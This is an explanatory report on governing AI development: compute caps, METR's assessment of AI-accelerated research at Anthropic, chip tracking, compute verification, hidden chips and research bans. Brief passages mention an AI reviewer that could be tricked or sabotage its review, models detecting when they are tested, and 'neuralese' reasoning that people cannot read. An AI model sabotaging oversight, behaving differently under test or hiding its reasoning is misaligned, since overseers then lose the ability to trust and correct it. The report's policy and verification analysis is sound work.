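The 13-month rate could also overstate or understate how long the cap would last. It comes from runs a million times smaller than the ceiling, and a new method that resembled the Transformer would bring a much larger gain at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^18, so the cap could fail sooner than 9.7 years. But the rate already includes one invention as important as the Transformer, so the cap could last much longer if researchers found nothing comparable.

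Models that only match the best ones from the starting date might not be dangerous, since people would have lived with those for years. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much effective compute as the largest run, the cap would last another 2.1 years with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, or 3.6 years with it doubling every 13 months.

Because the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a compute cap looks more useful than the older estimate suggests. Forethought concludes that this weakens the case for banning research as well, since a hard cap would lose its effect more slowly. It also warns that the future may not resemble the past, because the methods still undiscovered at today's scales could be more or less valuable than those found at smaller ones.

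### What a slowdown in compute does to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on capabilities directly, using the time horizon, a measure devised by the AI evaluation group METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

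In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. Once growth is steady, this gives

growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + m × growth in experimental compute)

Here k and m are constants, and m measures how strongly additional experiments improve algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

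In the equation, a cap on training runs eventually removes only the first term, while a cap on all research compute would remove both terms in the long run. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by about 3.5× a year, while OpenAI's total research compute grew by about 3.3× a year, nearly the same rate as the time horizon. The two terms were therefore about equal, so a cap on training runs alone would remove only about half of the growth. Under a cap on all research compute, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

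Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers describe this as limited evidence because it covers only two families.

OpenAI's own spending forecast has compute growing more slowly from about 2028. Under that forecast, the model projects that AI that completes one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the old trend continued. OpenAI's compute keeps growing throughout the forecast, so a cap would cause longer delays if the model is right.

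But the model assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. AI that can do research would vastly increase that supply.

### Does research need more chips or more researchers?

An AI researcher needs ideas, code to test them and chips to run the tests. AI systems can now supply much of the code and some of the ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, this could speed up research enormously if skilled labour is the main constraint, but only a little if chips are, because thousands of automated researchers would have to share the same chips.

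Some algorithms' advantage grows with scale, which supports the first view. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer looked only six times as good as the LSTM, and a method whose advantage grows even faster might look worse than its rivals in a small test. Even clever researchers would need large experiments to recognise it. Developers also report that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

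Some evidence also supports the second view. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. Epoch AI suggests that some improvements, such as better practice problems for reinforcement learning, might not require larger runs.

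Scher concludes that public evidence doesn't establish how much compute limits frontier research. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to measure how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Epoch AI leans towards a strong compute bottleneck, but gives about a 15% chance that, after full automation, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in compute or human labour. This is close to the situation under a strict cap. Their condition is

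(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each factor is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The second, for example, is how much research effort rises when AI capability does. Progress accelerates if the product of the factors is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, because each round of improvement then contributes less to the next.

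They calculate, using an index that combines many benchmark results, that each additional point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising, and the data are poor enough that the true figure could be above or below 15%.

The acceleration could also be temporary. If AI is much better at speeding up some parts of training than others, progress would surge while those parts improved, then slow because of the remaining parts. For instance, software that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast on the same chips.

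### The evidence from Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined the performance of released and unreleased models and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

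In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

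The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. AI also tends to improve fastest on tasks with clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

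The finding is still hard to square with a model in which algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows. It fits better with the view that more research labour matters, even when it comes from AI. It doesn't show that automated research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, since Anthropic's compute was still growing. A doubling could also be the temporary surge that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

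In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This claim is much stronger than METR's and depends on no new bottleneck appearing.

### What automated research would do to a cap

If compute is the bottleneck and the agreement limits research compute as well as individual training runs, the slower rates in the table are the better guide, because automated researchers would have few chips for testing their ideas. Over a long cap, however, they would probably turn to methods that work well within the permitted scale. Frontier developers have had little reason to look for such methods, so efficiency might improve faster than it did at small scale in the past.

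If labour is the bottleneck, the table is too optimistic. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4× a year, and gives 3× a year as a conservative figure for efficiency gains. On these figures, effective compute has grown about 12× a year. If each 12-fold increase brings the same gain in capability, effective compute would have to grow 12 × 12 = 144× a year for capability to rise twice as fast. If training runs still grew 4× a year, efficiency would have to improve 144 / 4 = 36× a year.

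At that rate, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would match a 5 × 10^26 run in about 1.7 years. With METR's lower figure of 1.4×, efficiency would improve about 8× a year, and the same developer would need three years. Both results assume the acceleration would continue under a cap, which is most plausible if companies could keep using their existing models as researchers, with unlimited chips for small experiments. To keep the cap equally strict at the faster rate, governments would have to lower it to 10^22 FLOP within about 15 months.

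## Checking how chips are used and finding undeclared ones

If better methods force governments to keep lowering a compute limit, each new limit helps only to the extent that they can check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. A government has to confirm that its rival's declared computing follows the rules, and that the rival does no undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centres. Both tasks start with counting chips.

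### From the factory to the data centre

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspectors at those factories could record the identifying number of every chip that leaves. Each company that handled a chip afterwards would document the transfer, and the final owner would register the site where it was installed. Inspectors would then visit the sites and check that chips picked at random from the register were there. Between visits, cameras and jointly guarded entrances would show whether anyone had taken chips out. The START nuclear treaty provided for similar continuous monitoring.

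None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up the register and the counting in under a year, and the guarded entrances in under two. The obstacle is political, since both countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Tracking chips makes more sense than looking for suspicious buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most without AI chips, and satellite images are unlikely to show which ones have them.

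Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, because there are millions of them and no central record. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose requiring the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors could compare these with each country's declarations, then check further using satellite images and electricity data. Outside researchers already do some of this work without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how many leading chips the largest American cloud companies and Chinese customers own. In November 2026, Epoch AI also estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

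Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its response would show roughly how far away it was. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and they doubt that existing chips protect such keys well enough against a determined state.

### Accounting for chip-hours

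Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out how they are being used. One approach is to audit computing time like money. The owner reports how each chip's time was used, inspectors confirm as much of the report as they can, and then they check whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. A data centre with 100,000 of them provides 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known in late 2025, would use 278 million chip-hours, or 32% of the total. Inspectors could rule out such a run by confirming the owner's report for a little over two thirds of the chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI agreement, would use only 556,000 chip-hours, or 0.06%, so inspectors would have to confirm more than 99.9% to rule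 it out.

So a low ceiling is much harder to check by accounting than a high one. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for computations on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the MIRI ceiling.

### Confirming the owner's report

Inspectors could measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them, because training and inference produce different patterns. Scher and Thiergart think these measurements alone would be unreliable against a state trying to deceive inspectors. They would be more useful if inspectors could briefly read the code while taking them, to learn what power use and data traffic to expect from an approved job.

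Recomputation gives stronger evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how it could work between governments that distrust each other completely. Devices on the data centre's cables copy the traffic and compute a hash of each batch, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. Both governments receive the hashes, while the data stays with its owner. Later, inspectors choose some hashes at random and the owner has to produce the matching data. Computers in a sealed room inside the data centre confirm the match, rerun the computation and compare the results. Normally the inspectors learn only whether the sample passed.

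Random sampling keeps the amount of checking manageable, because inspectors need to catch only one false job to expose a government's secret cheating. Suppose one declared job in a thousand is false and inspectors recheck 5,000 jobs. If a recheck always exposes a false job, the chance that they find none is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day.

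A mismatch would not always mean cheating, because computers sometimes make errors and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips unless the software keeps the order of operations the same. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as a breach, but excusing every mismatch as a fault would give cheats a ready explanation. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree beforehand on how much more the owner must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

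Each government would suspect hidden functions in monitoring equipment that used the other's processors. Baker and colleagues include devices that both sides have vetted among their options, but Cankaya thinks vetting complex chips is close to hopeless. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own computers, and the system releases a result only if their outputs match. Both sides must trust only simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters that send each side an identical signal, and an inspector can examine these parts under a microscope.

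*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies the same principle to the devices on the cables. It estimates that a demonstration would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Similar equipment is already sold without the protections against a hostile state. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, used 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic.

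### Inference-only data centres

Inspectors could skip much of this at a site that was physically unsuited to large training runs. During training, chips constantly exchange the adjustments they are making to the weights, whereas a model that answers questions needs to send out little more than text. So an agreement could let chips communicate freely within a small group (Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example) and only slowly with anything outside it. Inspectors would check the cables and networking equipment, and would not need to see the code.

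*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists two such measures that governments could put in place securely with a year's notice: removing the fast connections, and limiting the remaining ones to 100 kilobits a second. A link of that speed carries about 2,000 words of text a second, but it would take two and a half years to carry a full set of adjustments for a model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each (8 × 10^12 bits in total).

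The restriction would make it harder to use the chips for images and video, which need much faster links than text. It might have to become stricter, since researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. Regularly wiping the chips' memory would make training harder still, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes this as possibly impractical, because a wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory.

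### What is ready

| Method | What it checks | Time needed | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Ready now | Baker and colleagues |
| Registering and counting chips | Where declared chips are | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Removing or slowing links between groups of chips | Whether a site could do a large training run | 1 year | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
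| Monitoring technology for declared data centres | What the chips there are doing | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Secure processor beside each AI chip | What that chip is doing | Under 2 years to design and test, then time to fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location signals from chips | Where chips are, without a visit | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Security features inside new AI chips | What each chip is doing | 3 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |

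The estimates for new devices deserve some scepticism. Scher and Thiergart gave theirs in November 2024, and in mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten still put the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Cankaya blames slow progress partly on a shortage of people and the lack of a shared goal. A shared goal may be emerging, since Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a first version, which combines devices attached to existing hardware with a sealed checking cluster. But Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably get around the hardware methods until developers have built them and attacked them in realistic tests.

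Cost looks like a smaller problem, though nobody has yet installed the equipment at scale. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya believes governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%.

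### How the rule affects the difficulty

A ban on large training runs is the easiest compute rule to check because these runs take a great many chip-hours and require the chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors can look for both signs without knowing what the model is for. They also don't need a perfect system. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a forbidden run take at least 100 times as long, which would turn a three-month project into a 25-year one.

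Checking that a company uses at most 20% of its computing for research is harder, since inspectors have to know the purpose of each job. A data centre could run only inference and still be used entirely for research. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the split between training and inference, reveal too little to check compliance with rules of this kind, and wants the system to record evidence of every job. Inspectors could then compare the jobs with customer accounts. A rule about shares can tolerate small errors, though, because not much harm follows if a company's true figure is 22% when its limit is 20%.

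Establishing that a training run uses no new method is even harder. Recomputing a sample can prove that a particular program ran, but a person or an AI system has to read the program and decide whether its method is new. Missing even one new method could matter a great deal, because that method might make every later run more efficient. Cankaya's records would help a little, since inspectors could return to old jobs with better analysis software. Chip monitoring also does little to check the research that produces new methods.

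All these rules concern large data centres, which makes them easier to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check many kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. To check compliance with those rules, governments would have to let rivals examine military equipment in the field.

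### Inspectors inside AI companies

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, argue that the United States and China could send inspectors into each other's AI companies without waiting for new tools.

Under their proposal, called Whole-Lab Inspection, inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and examine equipment. They could also read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of their experiments, so letting inspectors see the work could be as simple as giving them access to those logs and to company messages.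 AI systems would read the material and flag anything suspicious for a person to investigate.

This would let governments check compliance with rules that devices on cables can't monitor. To prevent AI systems from designing their successors without human direction, inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most computing and check whether they are for capabilities research. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and make sure only people start training runs. Rules that permit post-training on some subjects and forbid it on others would also become practical, because inspectors could see whether a company's training tasks taught coding, computer use or medical diagnosis. Choussat and Khoja think inspections alone might support many years of delay, during which engineers could develop better technical checks.

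The drawback is that each country would see the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are already poorly protected. Employees move between companies and discuss discoveries on internal message boards, and a foreign state can bribe staff or hack networks. A country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival anyway.

Choussat and Khoja are probably right that a good deal leaks today, but inspectors with permanent access to the code would learn far more than a spy who obtains pieces of it. The country with the better methods would also give up more. They compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. But reading training code teaches an inspector how to train the model, which is more than anyone learns about building a warhead by counting them. If either country had a covert project, its inspectors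 might bring home the methods the project needed.

Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures where governments need these checks, model weights and code will be among a state's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. But they also say that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, and Whole-Lab Inspection relies on the same point. A government that wants detailed rules within months probably has to accept exposing this information, but one that can wait two years, or settle for a rule about large training runs, can keep most of it secret.

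### Hidden chips

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in large data centres, and sales records would lead to most of the others. The project's median estimate is that a competent covert project by China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. It thinks the figure for the United States is probably similar but has studied it less closely. These percentages are the project's own judgments and have wide uncertainty. The optimistic end of its range for unmonitored computing is about 0.1%.

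Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and then to China's alone, which makes a large difference to how many chips could be missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so missing 1.5% would leave the equivalent of 30,000 unaccounted for. The world's total was probably nearer 19 million, going by the growth rate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection by the same team, and 1.5% of that is about 285,000.

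Estimates of recent smuggling show how poor the starting information is. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The low and high figures differ by 1.3 million, more than ten times 0.5% of the world's computing power at the time. Governments negotiating an agreement would know more than outside researchers, since they could demand company records. China would also have a reason to declare smuggled chips it wanted to keep using openly, but the American side still could not start from a reliable count.

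AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's chip stock would grow tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027, or about 2.25× a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s. At that rate it would reach a billion in late 2030. The table shows what half a percent of the stock would mean at each size, assuming that the hidden chips run at 50% utilisation. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the other side could tolerate at most 50,000 H100-equivalents.

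| World total, in H100-equivalents | Half a percent | Time for the hidden chips to do a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Share of chips to account for if at most 50,000 may be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (March 2025) | 50,000 | 7.6 months | 99.5% |
| 100 million (December 2027) | 500,000 | 23 days | 99.95% |
| 1 billion (late 2030) | 5 million | 2.3 days | 99.995% |

The share of the world's computing power that may go unaccounted for is the largest hidden amount a government can tolerate, divided by the world total. This share shrinks as the total grows. It also shrinks as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model then needs less computing power and the tolerable hidden amount falls. If the total grows 2.25× a year while the computing power needed for a dangerous model halves, the tolerable share shrinks 4.5-fold every year. Plan A lets computing power keep growing, so it needs increasingly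 accurate checks, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges.

A hidden stock that starts at 0.5% of the world's chips can become a smaller share over time. If China hid 500,000 chips before an agreement began and inspectors then watched every factory, the hidden stock would stay at 500,000 while the world total grew. By the time the total reached a billion, the hidden share would be only 0.05%. It would hold steady only if chips kept leaking from new production at the same rate. Unexplained use of declared chips, however, would grow with the total, because a monitoring system that misses 0.5% of activity misses ten times as much computing when there are ten times as many chips.

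If a covert project could build a dangerous model with a fixed amount of computing, it would be a threat however much everyone else had, so the amount matters more than the share. The share matters more if the fear is that the project would overtake the open ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway improvement and a decisive advantage.

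Inspectors would have some chance of finding such a project before then. Scher and Thiergart think that satellites, electricity records and spies may be effective at detecting data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips, though they would rely on these less than on tracking chips from the factory. A covert project would also need experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to leading AI development or chip production, few enough for governments to check whether any had joined a secret project.

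## Banning algorithmic research or making it public

Chip monitoring does little to stop researchers from finding better training methods, since they can test many ideas on a handful of chips. To address this, the MIRI agreement would outlaw much of the research. Plan A would regulate the research but make nearly all of it public, so that companies would gain less from doing it.

### What a ban would cover

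Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks threefold too. A limit that started at 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and to home computers some time later. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, about two years of ordinary progress, and another jump like that might come with little warning. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than neural networks. People learn from much less data than today's models, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

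The agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- decentralised training that would work outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

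Chip design is on the list partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

Another MIRI draft of the same provision, *Article VIII*, is broader. It omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically", so a training method that made the finished model slightly cheaper to run would count as restricted research. It also covers all AI research outside machine learning, and any training method suited to consumer hardware.

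Both drafts divide restricted research into controlled research, which may continue while governments monitor it, and banned research, which must stop. A Research Controls division decides which class a project belongs to, answers researchers' questions and can later move the boundary between the two classes. Governments also may not help banned research anywhere else by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list long because a company in one country could hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

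### Hard cases

Neither draft classifies particular methods, and one of the people who worked on the MIRI agreement has acknowledged that the team doesn't yet have good answers about the details.

An improved filter for training text, for example, looks like restricted research because better data makes a model more capable. But developers also use filters to remove images of child abuse, and could use them to remove instructions for making biological weapons. The technique may be the same in each case. Scher suggests rules that would require less judgment from inspectors, such as limits on the amount of AI-generated training data, on which models may produce it, or on the subjects the data may cover. These rules would still allow better filters for human writing.

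Interpretability, the study of how a network's inner workings produce its behaviour, is mainly safety research. Suppose a team studying a network finds that a third of it does almost nothing. Developers could leave out that third and train a better model with the same FLOP. The team could not have declared this in advance, and Scher accepts that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. An exemption for safety work would permit the study, but someone would still have to decide whether the team could publish the result.

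Pure mathematics provides an example that neither draft discusses. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and outside researchers have independently proved that the faster method works. The best earlier method took about n^2.37 operations, and the method taught in schools takes n^3. For n = 10,000, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The real saving is much smaller, because methods of this kind usually need so much extra computation that they are worthwhile only for matrices far larger than any in AI.

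If someone found a practical version, though, almost every training run would need less compute, so developers could do more under the same FLOP cap. The MIRI agreement would presumably restrict that version. Restricting the theorem as well would mean policing research on a problem that mathematicians have studied for decades for reasons unrelated to AI. Governments could allow the theorem and restrict only software that applies it to AI chips, but a skilled programmer or an AI system might quickly write that software from the theorem.

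One reader of the agreement has suggested banning any method that other researchers can copy into a different field and that still performs well there. This rule would allow a program that works only on proteins. It would have covered the Transformer, which its inventors designed for translation, but it would also cover many ordinary statistical methods.

### How much research a few chips allow

A research ban would be unnecessary if a compute cap already prevented most of the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests whether a cap would do so, using 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

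About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A cap on total FLOP at the level used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21, would also have allowed about half. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which one H100 at 50% utilisation could perform in less than a day. Nine innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading a model across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

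The MIRI agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s and runs of up to 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. Roughly half of the innovations, perhaps more, would probably have been possible within those limits. Barnett concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own, and that they would probably need to be combined with legal restrictions.

Some features of the study make small clusters look more useful than they are. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and Barnett did not count later work that confirmed an innovation in larger models. The study also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few whose value grows with scale account for most of the measured progress. However, researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, which would make small clusters more useful. The study also leaves out post-training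 and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and including them could change the result in either direction.

Experiments are also getting larger. The FLOP used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5× a year, and the hardware used grew about 2.1× a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a compute cap would then block much more research than Barnett's main figure suggests.

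The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the rapid progress towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. This is compatible with Barnett's result, which concerns what researchers could have discovered under a cap, not how long they would have taken. With a tenth of the chips, they might still find most of the same methods, but years later.

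### Checking a research ban

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking or encouraging compliance with a research ban.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations with the skills to break the ban | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
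| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, screening the work that AI models do |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of AI that can do AI research |

Rewarding whistleblowers is among the cheapest ways to detect banned research. Scher suggests following a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Any project with several employees would then have to worry that one of them might report it, and governments would gain little new power to abuse.

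Automated code review would suit known AI companies. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only whether it had found a breach. This would expose far fewer trade secrets than letting foreign inspectors read everything. But the inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review.

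Another check relies on covert projects being short of chips. A project might discover a new method on a small hidden cluster and then want to use a large declared data centre for the main training run. Inspectors reviewing the training code there would find a method that is not on the approved list, which would be evidence of illegal research. A project that did all its training on hidden chips would escape this check but could not use the world's largest data centres.

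Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvement. If training compute and methods are supposed to be fixed, a surprisingly good model suggests that someone has broken a rule. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate further, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against covert projects, and automated review at declared companies. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

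### The number of researchers

Researchers may be easier to track than small computing clusters. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the published contributor lists for six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no list, they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The essential group may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with an enormous computing budget to build a leading model.

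Wider definitions include far more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. An intelligence agency could follow 5,000 people but not ten million, so tracking works best if new methods come from established experts. Governments could also pay those experts to do other work. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

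A ban could greatly reduce algorithmic research without catching everyone, since most researchers obey the law and investors would withdraw their money. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

How much progress would slow depends on how strongly it varies with research effort. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the 10^24 ceiling would match the largest runs of late 2025 after about 5.7 years. If effort fell to 10% of its current level and progress slowed in proportion, catching up would take 57 years. But halving the number of researchers may not halve progress, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. If the speed of progress varies with the square root of effort, catching up at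 10% effort would take about 18 years.

### When AI systems do the research

These estimates assume that people do the research. Most projects now need both experts and chips, but Scher points out that a project will need only chips once AI can do the work. It would then have few employees who might talk to a journalist or an inspector, and the threat of prison would do little to slow its research. Anyone with the weights could also make more copies of an AI researcher, and a small model might run on consumer hardware.

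Automated research would be easier to inspect in one respect, because close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Inspectors could screen every request to a model, and every answer, for forbidden research, as many AI companies already do for other prohibited uses. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the screening would have to cover nearly every cluster in the world, and users could disguise their requests.

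Governments might instead let chips run only approved models, but nobody can yet prove that a model can't do AI research. For new models, Scher suggests rules such as limiting code to 5% of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. Those rules would come too late for the models that already write code and run experiments at AI companies. A research ban therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, and much of the easier period may already have passed.

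### Publishing everything

The AI Futures Project recommends what it calls total research transparency. It argues that an AI company's main advantage over its competitors is its methods. If competitors could copy every discovery immediately, companies would have less reason to race for the next one. Publication would also help smaller companies catch up, which serves the plan's aim, as Axios describes it, of spreading power across more companies and countries.

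One example in the plan is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Many researchers would prefer that models keep reasoning in ordinary language so that people can check it for signs of trouble. Each company still has a motive to explore neuralese, because a competitor might develop it first. Under total transparency, a company could see that nobody else was seriously trying to develop it, and would gain little by trying itself.

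Companies would do their research at special sites that both governments monitor. They would keep model weights and some of the data sealed. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into a separate database, from which anyone could request information. Outsiders could also rent chips at these sites and run their own experiments on the newest models.

To make weights harder to steal, the system would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for a share. Even with the whole connection, a thief would need about 12 days to send out a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each. That isn't long, so the limit would work only alongside the public copy of all outgoing data, where others might notice the theft.

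Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a researcher at METR, describes how outside assessment works without this access. For a report on the danger of losing control of AI, METR had to show the companies how each question related to that danger. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, but not for a full description of how a company trained them. The companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the material. The researcher quotes a friend who compared this to being a security inspector who has no plans of the building and can only ask whether any doors are unlocked.

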